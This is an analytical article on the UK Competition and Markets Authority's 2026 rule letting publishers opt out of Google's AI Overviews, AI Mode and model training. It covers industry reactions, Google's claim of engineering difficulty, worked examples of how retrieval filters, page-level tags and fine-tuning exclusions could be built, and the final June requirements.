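On the day of the CMA's announcement, Google published a statement by Ron Eden, a principal in product management, who wrote that the company was "exploring updates" to its controls. He said new controls must not break Search in a way that left people with a "fragmented or confusing experience", and must be "simple and scalable" for website owners. He was optimistic about finding a way to give publishers more choice.

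Eden publicly described the work as exploration and, as Search Engine Journal's *Google May Let Sites Opt Out Of AI Search Features* pointed out, gave no timeline, technical details or firm commitment. Google had already told the CMA in private that an opt-out from grounding was technically feasible, though it would involve "massive complexity", and had indicated when the control might go live. The CMA withheld that timing from the published document.

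Publishers' groups mostly welcomed the CMA's draft but wanted it to go further. News Media Europe (2026) called it "necessary and proportionate" and said publishers had been subject to "compelled consent". The UK's News Media Association, whose members publish around 900 titles, also supported the draft. But its chief executive, Owen Meredith, doubted that "weaker behavioural remedies", meaning rules on Google's conduct, would be enough, according to InPublishing's *NMA welcomes CMA proposals on Google Search*. He wanted separate crawlers instead, which the CMA had provisionally rejected as more onerous.

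Foxglove's *UK regulator action on Google must secure meaningful urgent opt-out* (2026) objected that the CMA's public statement did not explicitly stop Google from penalising sites that opted out. The CMA's press release did omit this, but the draft rule banned Google from deliberately downranking those sites. Foxglove's concern was justified only for ranking losses that Google did not intend.

DMG Media wanted to reverse the default, so that Google would need a publisher's express consent before using its content in AI services. This would help small sites whose owners never look at Google's settings. It would also exclude from those services the pages of every owner who did nothing, including many who might have been happy to appear in AI answers. Impress and the Independent Media Association asked for something more varied than a "binary opt-out", and wanted the CMA to speed up its remaining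 measures.

The sharpest disagreement was over payment. Meredith wanted the CMA to make Google negotiate fair terms and called the 12-month wait "disappointing", according to Digiday's *Google's forced AI opt out*. Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association, said that an opt-out was essential but that it did not settle what publishers should receive for their content.

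*Google 'exploring updates' to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026) reported harsher criticism from Tim Cowen, a co-founder of Movement for an Open Web. He said AI Overviews would keep taking traffic from publishers whether or not they opted out, and that those that opted out would also lose the "meagre crumbs of traffic" from links inside the summaries. He wanted the CMA to unbundle Google's services and make the company compensate publishers for lost business.

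## What Sulina Connal told publishers on 11 February 2026

Connal spoke at News in the Digital Age, a one-day conference in London on AI and the business of journalism. More than 290 people from the news industry attended. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting business, hosted the conference with the Google News Initiative, Google's support programme for news organisations. Google was therefore answering publishers' complaints at an event it co-hosted. The CMA's consultation on the publisher requirement had two weeks left.

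Connal opened the day with Lisa MacLeod, a director of FT Strategies. According to FT Strategies, she described a "generational shift in user behaviour" that made it unsustainable for publishers to carry on as they were. The FT Strategies account of the day doesn't mention the opt-out. Tobitt reported the engineering remark five days later in Press Gazette, a trade publication about journalism. Her article quotes only parts of the talk, so Connal may have given details that it leaves out.

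### Her words about the controls

Connal said publishers had "pretty consistently" asked Google for more control over how their news appeared in Search, and she mentioned the proposals from "the authority in the UK". At that stage, she could tell them only that Google was "exploring more granular controls". She said implementing the controls was "a complex engineering, huge engineering project" because AI was "integral to how search works". She added that Google had been "highly intentional" in its approach and wanted to offer "simple, scalable tools".

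Most of this, including the talk of exploration and of simple, scalable tools, repeated Ron Eden's 28 January statement for Google. Eden had called the topic complex because controls could affect how people find information and how websites get found. Connal instead emphasised the engineering, as Google had already done in private with the CMA.

Connal didn't call the work impossible, and her talk of "implementing" the controls suggests that Google expected to build them, though she made no commitment. As reported, she gave no date, cost or team size, and her only technical explanation was that AI is integral to Search. That is a reason, since Google uses AI to rank its ordinary links as well as to write answers, but it doesn't identify which part of the work is hard. It isn't surprising that Connal spoke in general terms, because she manages Google's relations with publishers and not the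 engineering of Search. She gave so little detail, though, that her claim needs other evidence to support it.

A tool can be simple to use and still be a huge project to build. The Kent newspaper might see a single switch in Search Console, while Google had to make that switch work across every system that writes AI answers. "Simple" and "granular" are harder to reconcile, because the page-level control that the CMA had asked for would give publishers more settings to manage. Connal didn't explain what she meant by "granular". She might have meant a control that separated AI answers from ordinary listings, or one that worked on individual pages, which would require different engineering work.

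### How the remark changed as others reported it

Tobitt opens the article by stating that letting publishers opt out of AI Overviews "without affecting search" is a "huge engineering project". Only the last three words are Connal's. In the passage Tobitt quotes, Connal doesn't mention AI Overviews or opting out, or contrast AI features with the rest of Search.

The paraphrase is still fair, because the audience knew what the CMA had proposed and Google's own January statement was about letting sites opt out of its AI features. But the paraphrase can also suggest that the difficulty lies in protecting the ordinary results, which Connal doesn't say in the quoted words.

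Later articles described the problem more specifically than Connal had. On 17 February Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search engines, quoted the same passage and added that "the issue" was Google's wish to keep the controls from affecting its core search features. PPC Land wrote that the conference had clarified what Google considered the difficulty, which was to leave traditional indexing and ranking untouched. That may well be Google's view, and it resembles Eden's warning about breaking Search, but anyone who read only these articles could easily think that Connal had given a specific technical explanation.

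### Engagement data, Preferred Sources and subscriptions

Connal accepted that publishers needed more information before they could make "informed decisions about search AI features", and said that measuring users' engagement was "key to that". The CMA had just proposed to make Google supply engagement figures. Connal told publishers that Google had heard them "loud and clear", but in the reported remarks she didn't promise specific figures, such as the number of clicks an article received from AI Overviews.

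She said more about features that make publishers easier to find, such as Preferred Sources, which lets people choose news sites they want to see more often in the Top Stories box. If a reader in Maidstone chooses the Kent newspaper, Google shows her more of its stories there when it has published something fresh and relevant to her search. Google launched the feature in the United States in summer 2025 and extended it to English-language users worldwide that December. Connal said it was a response to publishers' concerns about user trust and "being found".

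Stein and Zaidi (2025) reported for Google in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* that people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources, and that someone who picks a source clicks through to it twice as often on average. People tend to choose sites they already like, and the click figure covers only readers who make a choice, so it doesn't mean that a publisher can double its traffic by joining in. Still, it gave publishers a reason to ask readers to choose them. The Guardian published instructions for adding it as a preferred source, and other news organisations made similar requests on their websites and in newsletters.

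On 27 May 2026 Google extended the feature to AI Overviews and AI Mode, where links to a reader's preferred sources now carry a badge. PPC Land's *Google extends Preferred Sources into AI Mode as new sites lose ground* objected that this rewards publishers with a loyal audience and offers little to newer and smaller sites. This seems right, because readers have to know a site before they can prefer it.

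Connal also said that the Gemini app will prioritise and highlight links to newspapers a user subscribes to. Stein and Zaidi had announced this feature in December, including a separate carousel for the links, and said it would come to AI Overviews and AI Mode later.

Connal pointed publishers worried about attribution to the additional links in AI Overviews. Google's December announcement was about AI Mode, where the company was adding more links within the text and short explanations of why a page might be worth visiting. Publishers' underlying worry was lost traffic, but Connal's colleague Arun Venkataraman claimed at another London event that week that Google's total search referrals had not fallen.

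Connal presented these changes as the result of a "two-way exchange" with publishers. They may bring some publishers more readers, but none of them allowed a newspaper to opt out of the AI answers.

### The Financial Times deal

Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times (FT), closed the conference. He announced that the FT had signed a deal with Google "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects", and praised Google for its willingness to listen and act. He said it had been "a long road" and that he didn't yet know precisely where the pilot would lead.

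Slade also said what he wanted from technology companies. In passages published by FT Strategies, he asked whether AI systems would treat journalism as raw material to scrape and summarise, or as the product of human judgement, which has a cost. He called this a moral, economic and institutional choice, "not a technical choice". He wasn't answering Connal, but his view clearly contrasts with her account of the opt-out.

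The FT was joining a programme that Google had started in December with the Guardian, *Der Spiegel*, *The Washington Post* and others. Google said it paid its partners for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". An API lets one computer system request data from another. The first experiments included audio briefings and AI-written overviews of articles on the publications' Google News pages.

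Slade used the word "licensing", which Google had avoided. Ponsford (2025) pointed out in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that OpenAI and Microsoft had described their deals as licences and Google had not. A licence, unlike a payment for display or delivery, suggests that Google needs permission to use the content. According to Digiday's *The Rundown*, Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told UK lawmakers that the company would pay for access to material such as archives but needed no licence to train on pages outside a paywall. Since the FT keeps most of its journalism behind a paywall, Google could pay for it without giving up that position.

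Neither company announced a price. The fullest account of the terms came six months later in Ponsford's *The prisoner's dilemma* (2026), which relied largely on unnamed industry sources. Ponsford reported that Google's AI deals ran for two years and that the FT and the Guardian were earning single-figure millions a year from theirs. Google was offering most major UK news publishers confidential terms that covered AI training, grounding and AI Mode and included a promise not to sue. One publisher that planned to sign said it could leave with 90 days' notice. The FT's contract is probably similar, but Ponsford was describing the deals in general. Google told him that the programme paid for "enhanced content rights", specialised delivery and experimental features.

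If the account is accurate, a newspaper that sells Google the right to ground AI answers in its articles may not be free to opt those articles out later. Ponsford warned that the CMA's rule could become largely irrelevant if most UK publishers signed such deals.

Buttle (2025) predicted this in *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, two months before the conference. He compared the new programme to Google News Showcase, a scheme from 2020 that pays publishers for appearing in Google News. He argued that Google was securing access to content before regulators could force it to offer real controls. The terms Ponsford reported fit this prediction but don't establish Google's motive, since a company might also pay for news to improve its products.

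Some publishers may have little freedom to refuse Google's AI programme. PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026) summarised a report by The Information, a technology publication, that publishers who declined would eventually lose their annual fee for appearing in Google News. Google told Ponsford it was still renewing Showcase agreements.

At the conference, Connal promised both "more focused deals" and a "slightly more scaled approach". The news programme later grew from more than 200 publications in August to over 400 in October, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). CNN and Axios were among the new members, BNN Bloomberg reported in *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026).

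Google was also testing a scheme that a small publisher could join. *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described an "AI contribution pilot" that pays a site when Google judges that its content contributed significantly to an answer in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode. The site sees a monthly sum in Search Console but no explanation of how Google calculated it. Google had approached at least dozens of publishers, and the scheme appealed more to small and medium-sized ones. It partly answers PPC Land's February complaint that Google paid large publishers while small ones lost traffic and got nothing. The Kent newspaper could perhaps earn something this way without a legal team, though it would have to trust Google's calculations.

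### The first reactions

Paul Bannister of Raptive posted the best-known reply on LinkedIn on 17 February. PPC Land reported that he contrasted Google's plans to hire "tens of thousands of engineers" and spend "literally a trillion dollars" on chips and electricity with what he took to be its claim that it could not build a way for publishers to exclude their content.

Even if those numbers are exaggerated, Google could afford the work. The CMA's upper estimate for the whole publisher requirement is £40 million a year, a small fraction of Google's spending on AI. It is also fair to ask whether Google made the work a priority. Its staff had listed possible opt-outs in April 2024, so if the project was going to take a long time, the company could have started it earlier.

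Bannister's comparison doesn't show that the work was small or quick. A company can't always speed up a change to a complicated system by assigning more people to it, especially if they don't know the system. More chips don't settle how an opt-out should behave or whether it has accidentally changed a site's ranking. Bannister also attributed to Google the claim that the project was impossible, but Connal had only called it huge.

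Wicky Sri, who works at a start-up, made the same mistake in a comment that AI could write thousands of lines of code but an opt-out was somehow "impossible". Sri's point about code has some merit, because AI can make a large software project cheaper, but Google would still have to test the result on a search engine that billions of people use. Another commenter, Adam Gallagher, called the remark an excuse and wrote that Google "obviously" had the resources. Bannister's post received 27 reactions, so the thread is evidence of what some critics thought, not of opinion across the industry.

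Vic Daniels, a reader of Search Engine Roundtable, wrote that if the project was so large, Google should wind back AI Overviews until it could do the right thing. This argument holds even if Connal was entirely correct about the engineering, because the longer the project took, the longer publishers would have to choose between supplying Google's AI answers and giving up their snippets. Google had offered them no interim option.

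## Why an opt-out could be hard to build

To offer an opt-out from AI answers, Google has to record a publisher's choice, apply it whenever an AI feature looks for sources, and keep that choice from affecting ordinary search results. It may also have to change how it trains its models. Google told the CMA before the January proposal that a new control would need direct integration with Search's crawling, indexing and serving systems. According to the CMA, Google later argued that Search is an integrated product, not just a collection of separable features.

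Some of this work is much harder than the rest. Suppose the Kent newspaper's site has 100,000 pages, and its editor wants to keep 500 investigations out of Google's AI answers without changing their ordinary search listings. Google publishes little about how its AI features work internally, but the general design of such systems is well known, and Google has given regulators some details.

### Keeping a whole site out of grounding

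Withdrawing all 100,000 pages would be simpler. AI Overviews use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program called a retriever finds pages and a language model uses passages from them to answer the question. An opt-out from grounding removes the newspaper's passages from those given to the model. The model stays the same, so Google doesn't have to retrain it.

The natural place for a filter is between the retriever and the model:

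1. The newspaper changes a setting for its whole site, and Google stores the choice with the site's address.
2. A reader asks a question, and the retriever returns perhaps 30 passages, each with the address of its page.
3. The filter looks up each address and removes passages from sites that have opted out.
4. The model writes its answer from the remaining passages.

A page's address shows which site it belongs to, so Google doesn't need to revisit the newspaper's pages for this. A computer can look up 30 addresses in a tiny fraction of a second.

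But one filter may not be enough. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode rely heavily on "corroboration with grounding sources". If Google looks for some of those sources after the model has drafted its text, it has to filter again, or a link to the newspaper could appear beside the answer. If Google reuses saved answers to common questions, it also has to discard any that drew on the newspaper's pages. Discover's AI summaries need the same check.

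Google's point about integration is strongest here. Each check is easy, but engineers must find every route by which a page can reach a model, and the opt-out fails if they miss one. Google also keeps adding routes. On 19 May 2026, it announced more AI features for Search, including agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

Still, Google had already done much of this work for the nosnippet tag. It told the CMA that Search would not use pages with that tag "for creating AI Overviews or displaying alongside AI Overviews", an exclusion that covers both the model's sources and the links beside the answer.

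Google had no marker that blocked these AI uses but left the snippet in place. How much work it would take to add one depends on how Google built nosnippet. If each feature checks the tag separately, engineers can add a second marker that only the AI features check. If Google instead removes the page's text before any feature receives it, engineers have to rebuild that step so that the text reaches the ordinary listing but not the AI features. The public evidence doesn't settle which design is closer to Google's.

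### Withdrawing 500 pages out of 100,000

If all 500 investigations are in one directory, Google can cover them with a single rule that checks the beginning of each address. But many news sites organise their addresses by date or subject, in which case the newspaper would have to mark each investigation separately, probably with a tag in the page's code.

As with noindex, Google learns of a new tag only when Googlebot next visits the page. The indexing system then reads the tag and stores a yes-or-no flag in its record of the page. The filter can leave the page out only after Google copies the updated record to the computers that answer searches.

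Storing the flags would be easy. If Google's index held 400 billion pages, a one-bit flag for each would take up 50 gigabytes, not counting copies. The CMA put the size of the whole index at 100 million gigabytes.

In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (25 February 2026), Google warned that some of the draft rules would have "disproportionate and detrimental consequences". The CMA reported the company's argument that page-level controls would require Google to crawl and re-crawl content constantly, at a cost to itself and to publishers. Google also predicted user confusion and a "fragmented and inconsistent user experience".

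Publishers thought an opt-out would be simpler to build. Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* and the News Media Association's submission both argued that page-level control was technically feasible and that Google could provide it with a tag like those it already offered. The CMA largely agreed, noting that it had seen no evidence that page-level controls would require more crawling and that Google already offered similar choices for individual pages.

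Whether Google needs extra visits depends on how quickly an opt-out has to work. Suppose Googlebot normally visits every page on the newspaper's site once every 30 days.

| How Google looks for changed tags | Visits in the month | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits for its normal visits | 100,000 | None |
| Makes one extra visit to each of the 500 investigations | 100,500 | 0.5% |
| Visits the 500 investigations every day | 114,500 | 14.5% |
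| Visits every page every day | 3,000,000 | 2,900% |

Google's prediction of constant re-crawling applies only to the last two rows. Google would have to re-crawl constantly if publishers could change any page's tag at any time and expect a result within a day. An ordinary tag takes effect at Google's next normal visit, so it requires no extra crawling. A site can also tell Google which pages have changed by listing them in a sitemap, a file that helps crawlers find its pages.

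Some publishers did want fast controls. Several respondents told the CMA that the benefits depended on whether the controls were automatable, interoperable or fast-acting. Google replied that requiring these features would be disproportionate and would not make the controls more effective. The newspaper has good reason to want a fast control. If an AI Overview wrongly accuses someone and cites one of the newspaper's investigations, a tag that takes a month to work is of little help.

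If the newspaper could submit the page's address to Google, Google could avoid the delay because it would not have to visit the page to learn of the choice. Its Search Console tool for temporarily hiding pages already works in a similar way. In January, the CMA suggested extending Search Console so that a publisher could quickly block one page from AI answers while keeping it in the ordinary results.

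Google also argued that withdrawing single pages might not fix systematic errors in AI answers. This is probably right, because an error made with one article may recur with another. But it affects how useful the control would be, not whether Google can build it. The same is true of the warning about a fragmented experience. If the newspaper withdraws its investigations but not its daily news, AI answers will draw on only part of its work, and readers may get a less complete answer because of the publisher's choice.

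Google later confirmed to the CMA that page-level controls were feasible but said it would need nine months. It attributed the longer timetable to additional engineering work and another reason that the published decision omits, so outsiders can't tell how much of the nine months was for engineering.

Google also said that both it and publishers would suffer if it introduced its own page-level method and the industry then settled on another. This is a reasonable concern, since a publisher with a large archive doesn't want to mark its pages twice. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on how websites should express their preferences about AI. In its *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, the CMA promises to reconsider this part of the rule if another industry standard emerges.

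### Keeping pages out of fine-tuning

Content is harder to remove from a trained model than from grounding, because training mixes each page's effect on the model with the effects of later pages.

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0, and each training page moves it halfway towards that page's target. One of the newspaper's investigations has a target of 10, so it moves the parameter from 0 to 5. The next page, from another site, has a target of 20, so it moves the parameter from 5 to 12.5. Without the investigation, that page would have moved the parameter from 0 to 10.

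Suppose Google tries to remove the investigation's effect by subtracting the 5 points it added. The parameter falls from 12.5 to 7.5, but the correct value is 10. The subtraction fails because the second page's effect depended on the value the investigation had given the parameter.

Real models have billions of parameters, and developers typically adjust them by some version of the rule θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old, x). Here θ is the parameters, x is a batch of text, L is the model's error on that text, ∇L is how the error changes with each parameter, and η sets the size of the adjustment. Because each adjustment starts from θ_old, it depends on all the earlier ones. To remove a page's influence exactly, Google would have to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that page and repeat all the later training without it. Approximate methods exist, but it is hard to prove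 that they have removed all of the page's influence.

When Google discussed separate crawlers with the CMA, it cited estimates that training its models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It could not sensibly repeat even a fraction of that training whenever a site opted out. The CMA accepted this, and its notes do not require Google to remove content already added to its models.

Leaving pages out of future fine-tuning is easier. Before each round of training, Google can check the list of opted-out pages and remove them from the data. The difficulty comes from sharing models. Google told the CMA that it uses its fine-tuned models for several jobs in Search, including interpreting queries and ranking pages. If one model both ranks pages and helps write AI answers, Google has three options:

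- It can remove the newspaper's investigations from the training data, and the model may become worse at judging how relevant they are to a search.
- It can leave them in, and the model that writes the AI answers will still have learned from them.
- It can train two models, one with the investigations for ranking and one without them for AI answers.

Google warned that the first option could lead to "downranking or mis-ranking" and that the third would probably mean maintaining duplicate models. It called the distinction between generative and ranking models a "false dichotomy", because models can come to be used beyond their original purpose. Liz Reid had made a broader version of this argument in the US court case.

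DMG Media and Guardian Media Group disagreed, arguing that Google's generative and ranking systems were already distinct and could stay that way without a major technical burden. Neither company can see inside Google's systems, so their argument alone doesn't refute Google's account.

The harm to ranking is also likely to be small when few sites opt out. A ranking model learns general patterns from a vast number of pages, such as how the words of a question relate to the words of a useful answer, and can apply them to an investigation it never saw in training. The risk would be greater if most news publishers opted out, because the model would learn much less about how people write and search for news.

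Google also argued that this kind of training didn't threaten publishers' traffic. It said fine-tuning teaches a model how to process information, not what current information to display. A model that relied only on its training would be out of date and prone to making things up. This is a fair reason for a newspaper to treat grounding as more urgent than fine-tuning. But publishers had other concerns, including their bargaining position and the possibility that Google would rely more on fine-tuning if they withdrew from grounding.

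Google's position then changed. It gave the CMA its assurance about later fine-tuning of models that it uses exclusively to write AI answers, and did not expect to have to build any control beyond Google-Extended. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that the distinction was impractical, at least for the models it has now. However, the word "exclusively" leaves it unclear what happens with any model that also ranks pages. The published decision does not identify which models, if any, do both.

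The CMA concluded that the extra cost of covering fine-tuning was likely to be modest, because Google could expand Google-Extended and share some of the engineering with the new grounding control. It also expected the wider costs to be modest, but its first reason is removed from the published text. The rest of the argument is that Google has a very large index and can pay for content it needs.

Many publishers wanted separate switches for training, fine-tuning and grounding. This should be technically possible, because the three happen at different times. Google's objections, which concerned its products outside Search, were partly commercial. It feared "free-riding" by publishers that allowed grounding to keep their traffic but refused to help train the models. The CMA didn't require separate switches, and it thought that inside Search they might make the choice too complicated.

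### Leaving ordinary ranking unchanged

Google's ordinary ranking systems choose the pages that may become sources for an AI answer. They can score the newspaper's investigation before the filter removes it from the AI answer, so Google can use the same score in the list of links.

Google can test this part directly by running the same million searches twice on one copy of the index, once with the 500 investigations opted out and once without. The ordinary links and snippets should be identical both times. Any difference means the opt-out has affected something it shouldn't, and the engineers can trace the cause.

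Indirect effects, such as the loss of clicks that Google described to the CMA, are harder to rule out. Suppose a newspaper's investigation receives 1,000 clicks a month from Google, including 100 from links in AI Overviews, which it loses when the newspaper opts out. If Google's ranking systems treat clicks as a sign that a page is useful, they may slowly lower the investigation in the ordinary results without being designed to penalise the opt-out. Google could prevent this by ignoring clicks from AI answers when it ranks pages, but that would also change the ranking of other sites.

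The test with a million searches would not reveal such an effect, because it appears only after people have used the results for weeks. Google also changes its ranking systems often, rivals publish new articles, and readers lose interest in old stories, so if the newspaper's investigation drops from second place to fifth, the editor can't easily find out why. Google could compare a large group of opted-out pages with similar pages that stayed in, but publishers who opt out may differ from those who don't.

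The risk of such effects is a good reason to test the opt-out carefully, but a much weaker reason to expect it to be hard to write.

### Applying the opt-out only in the UK

The January draft defined "publisher" broadly, and Google was concerned that the rule could therefore apply to a foreign site's content in answers shown abroad. The CMA clarified that the rule applies to AI output shown to users in the UK, wherever the publisher is based.

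For grounding, this adds one step. Google estimates where a reader is, as it already does for local results. The filter removes the newspaper's investigations if she is in Maidstone, but Google may leave them in if she is in Dublin. Google would also have to store any saved answers separately for the UK, so that a reader in Maidstone doesn't receive one written for Dublin. The CMA expected little or no additional cost, and saw no evidence that Google would need duplicate models for grounding.

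Defining the rule by the publisher's location would have been harder because a Kent newspaper, for example, may belong to an American company and host its website in Ireland. Google's cost estimate for a report on the accuracy of its AI answers included extra costs for identifying UK-based publishers. The CMA avoided those costs by allowing a global report.

Training is harder to separate by country because a model that serves both Maidstone and Dublin has one set of parameters. Google can't leave the investigations out for one reader and include them for the other. It would have to train a separate model for the UK or leave them out for everyone. Google-Extended already works worldwide, which makes the second option easier. The CMA acknowledged that limiting fine-tuning to UK users might add some costs but judged them likely to be modest, based partly on information from Google that the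 published decision omits.

One system is easier to maintain than two, so Google has an engineering reason to offer a global control even though the CMA can require one only for UK users. Google may also have a commercial reason not to, because a global opt-out would let publishers withdraw from AI answers in countries where no regulator has asked for one.

### Counting impressions and clicks

To separate the figures for AI answers from those for ordinary results, Google has to record where on the page each link appeared. If the newspaper's article is both a source in an AI Overview and the third ordinary link below it, both links lead to the same page, so Google has to label them differently to count them separately.

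Google also has to decide what counts as an impression. A link may be visible at once, or the reader may have to open a longer list of sources to see it. A page can influence the wording of an answer without receiving a link, and a count of displayed links would miss this. These are mainly problems of definition, but publishers need to know which definitions Google uses to understand their figures.

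Separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode raise another problem. Google told the CMA that separate counts would not accurately reflect people's behaviour, because people increasingly move between the two. For example, a reader might see an AI Overview about a rail strike, ask a follow-up question in AI Mode, and then click on a newspaper's article. The click would come from AI Mode, although her search began with an AI Overview.

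Google could choose a simple rule, such as crediting the feature that contained the link. Publishers would then know what the number meant, even if it didn't describe the whole search. Google also objected that separate figures would be highly volatile and hard to compare over time, but the published decision omits the cause of the volatility, so nobody outside the process can judge that argument properly. The CMA did not require separate figures for each feature.

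The CMA wanted Google to let publishers identify visitors who came from an AI answer. Google could do this by adding a label to the link. The publisher's analytics software would read the label and show whether those visitors stayed longer or subscribed more often than others. Google argued that most publishers could judge the quality of their traffic with existing tools. The CMA disagreed, and considered the label less of a burden than making Google invent a new measure of quality.

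Google estimated that the engagement data would cost it up to £1 million a year on average, so by its own account the data is a small part of the project.

### One search for an investigation

Suppose one of the 500 investigations revealed that a local bus company had skipped brake checks on 40 buses. The newspaper has opted the article out of AI Overviews, Google has processed the change, and a reader in Maidstone searches for "are the buses in Maidstone safe".

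Google generates two related queries, "Maidstone bus brake checks" and "Maidstone bus company safety record". Its ranking systems find 12 useful pages and rank the investigation first, a rival news site's summary of it third, and a statement by the bus company fifth. In the ordinary results, the investigation keeps its first place and its snippet.

Google checks the reader's location and removes the investigation from the AI Overview's 12 possible sources. The model receives passages from the other 11, including the rival's summary. It writes that the company reportedly skipped brake checks on 40 buses, and links to the rival.

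The opt-out has worked as designed, because Google did not use the newspaper's page. The main finding still appears in the AI Overview, with a link to the rival. Opting out withdraws only the page's own text, so Google can still use other sites' reports of the same facts.

To remove the rival's summary too, Google's software would have to recognise that it came from the investigation and not from the rival's own reporting, which is difficult when the rival has rewritten the story and added a quotation from the bus company. Google would also be overriding the rival, which may want its page in AI answers. The CMA's ban on acquiring withheld content from other sources doesn't appear to cover another publisher's own article about the same facts.

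An exact copy is easier to recognise, because Google already looks for duplicate pages when it builds its index. If a partner site republishes the whole investigation with permission, Google could in principle apply the newspaper's choice to that copy. It would then have to decide whose choice counts when the two sites disagree.

The newspaper's other 99,500 pages can also undermine its opt-out. They may include a short news story about the investigation, a follow-up a week later and an editorial that repeats the main findings. Google can use these unless the newspaper opts them out as well. The editor may therefore have to opt out far more than 500 pages, or accept that AI answers will contain the findings but not the detail.

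But if nobody else has reported the story, the remaining 11 pages include the company's statement that all its buses are safe and nothing about the missed checks. The AI Overview may then repeat the company's claim directly above the investigation. Google could reduce this risk by not showing an AI answer, but it would first have to detect that the page it removed contained something important, which a filter that only looks up addresses can't do. The CMA expects that Google could find substitutes for withdrawn pages, but this is least likely for original investigations like this one.

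### How large the burden was

In January, the CMA's main argument about cost was that the new control could largely work within Google's existing systems, whereas separate crawlers would need new infrastructure. It still expected the cost to be "material". By June, it had concluded that the burden of the required controls was "unlikely to be high".

It based this on Google's (2026) announcement on 18 March that the company was "developing further updates" to let sites opt out specifically of AI features in Search. In January, Google had said only that it was exploring such updates. The announcement is good evidence that the work was feasible, but weak evidence that it would take little work. A company that expects a regulator to demand something may start building it even if it takes a lot of work.

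The controls Google already had and what it later conceded about page-level opt-outs and fine-tuning are better evidence for the CMA's conclusion.

Google's remaining argument was that its engineers would have to put off other work. CCIA, a trade association for technology and communications firms, raised concerns in its *Response to Consultation* about compliance costs and Google's incentive to innovate. Even at Google, presumably few engineers know Search's serving systems well enough to change them safely. Building an opt-out could be a serious burden for one team and still cost very little compared with the company's revenue.

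The CMA compared the work with the launch of Google-Extended. The published consultation document omits the new control's cost and expected launch date, as well as what seems to be the time Google-Extended took to launch. By the time of the June decision, Google expected to launch parts of the control that month.

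## What the regulator required in June 2026

The Publisher CR that the CMA imposed on 3 June 2026 lets publishers withhold their pages from more uses than the January draft did. But it requires less of Google in some respects, mainly in what the company must measure, publish and have checked. The binding text, in the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, has nine paragraphs and comes with 16 interpretative notes.

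| Subject | January draft | June rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training of AI models inside Search | No control | Control required |
| Page-level control | In the notes only | In the rule itself |
| Retaliation against sites that opt out | No deliberate downranking in Search | No penalties of any kind, in any country |
| Which sources need credit | Those making a "significant contribution" | No threshold |
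| Figures on the accuracy of AI answers | Expected | Not expected |
| First audit | By an independent party | Not required |
| Compliance reports | Every six months | Every six months for a year, then annually |

### Training inside Search

During the consultation, publishers disputed Google's claim that fine-tuning its AI models on their content carried "no realistic prospect of harm" to them (Tobitt, 2026, *UK publishers urge CMA to curb Google*). According to the CMA's *Proposed Publisher CR roundtable summary*, a few publishers found it hard to engage with Google's arguments because they knew so little about how its systems worked. The CMA responded that it didn't currently think a control over fine-tuning was necessary.

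By June the CMA had changed its mind. It accepted that Google might rely more on fine-tuning if publishers withdrew from grounding, and that publishers would have more bargaining power if they could refuse both. Google had also confirmed that it could keep withheld pages out of later fine-tuning.

Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, publishers opt out of this training through Google-Extended, the existing setting for Gemini, and opt out of grounding in AI Overviews and AI Mode through the new control. A site that wants to opt out of both therefore has to use two settings.

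Suppose the Kent newspaper wants to keep its links in AI Overviews but doesn't want Google to train on its articles. It can opt out through Google-Extended without using the new control. However, its articles will also stop appearing as sources for Gemini's answers, because Google-Extended covers both training and grounding outside Search.

Many publishers had asked the CMA to split Google-Extended into separate settings for grounding and training. Google objected to "free-riding" by publishers that would allow grounding but refuse training. The CMA kept the single setting for a different reason. It had seen no evidence that splitting it would help with either of its concerns, which were that Google could use its position in Search to gain an advantage in other AI products and that publishers didn't understand Google-Extended.

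Google has a point about training, since publishers that want traffic from a model would get none if nobody let Google train it. But "free-riding" is an odd description of a newspaper that lets Google use its articles to answer questions. Within Search, the two settings also allow the same combination that Google objected to elsewhere.

The CMA also widened the definition of Google's AI services outside Search. The January definition covered only services "offering information retrieval capabilities". The final text drops that condition and adds the models behind the services. Google should extend the controls to new services while developing them, because training happens before launch.

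### Single pages and retaliation

The rule now requires Google to give publishers control over directories and single pages. In January, Google could still have argued to the CMA that a switch for a whole site was enough. The CMA reasoned that more publishers would use the control if they could keep some of their pages in AI answers, and that this would give Google more reason to make taking part worthwhile. Moving the page-level requirement into the rule also let the CMA set a later deadline for that requirement.

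The controls must let publishers withhold pages "effectively and efficiently". The CMA added these words because publishers would gain little from a control that was hard to use. It didn't say how fast an opt-out must work or whether publishers must be able to automate it, as several had asked. Instead, it will discuss Google's design with the company.

The ban on retaliation is broader than before. Google must not penalise publishers for using the controls, whether by downranking their pages or "otherwise disadvantaging them" in ordinary search. Unlike the other duties, this one isn't limited to what people in the UK see. The CMA added it because publishers might fear that Google would respond to a UK opt-out by downranking their pages in other countries. If the Kent newspaper opts out and Google lowers its ranking in the United States as punishment, Google breaks the rule.

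The final version is weaker on how Google displays pages, though. The January draft banned Google from showing opted-out pages differently in ordinary results, and the notes covered any change that could reduce clicks. The June notes cover adverse changes whose purpose is to display those pages differently or reduce clicks to them. If Google showed larger pictures only for pages that had stayed in its AI answers, that difference alone would have broken the January version. Under the June version, Google could argue that it had another reason for the design. Under the June notes, publishers should still not lose their snippets for opting out.

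Publishers may get some help from another rule, which the CMA imposed two weeks later, on 17 June. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. A newspaper that loses its ranking after opting out could ask whether Google's criteria meet that standard, without having to show that Google meant to punish it.

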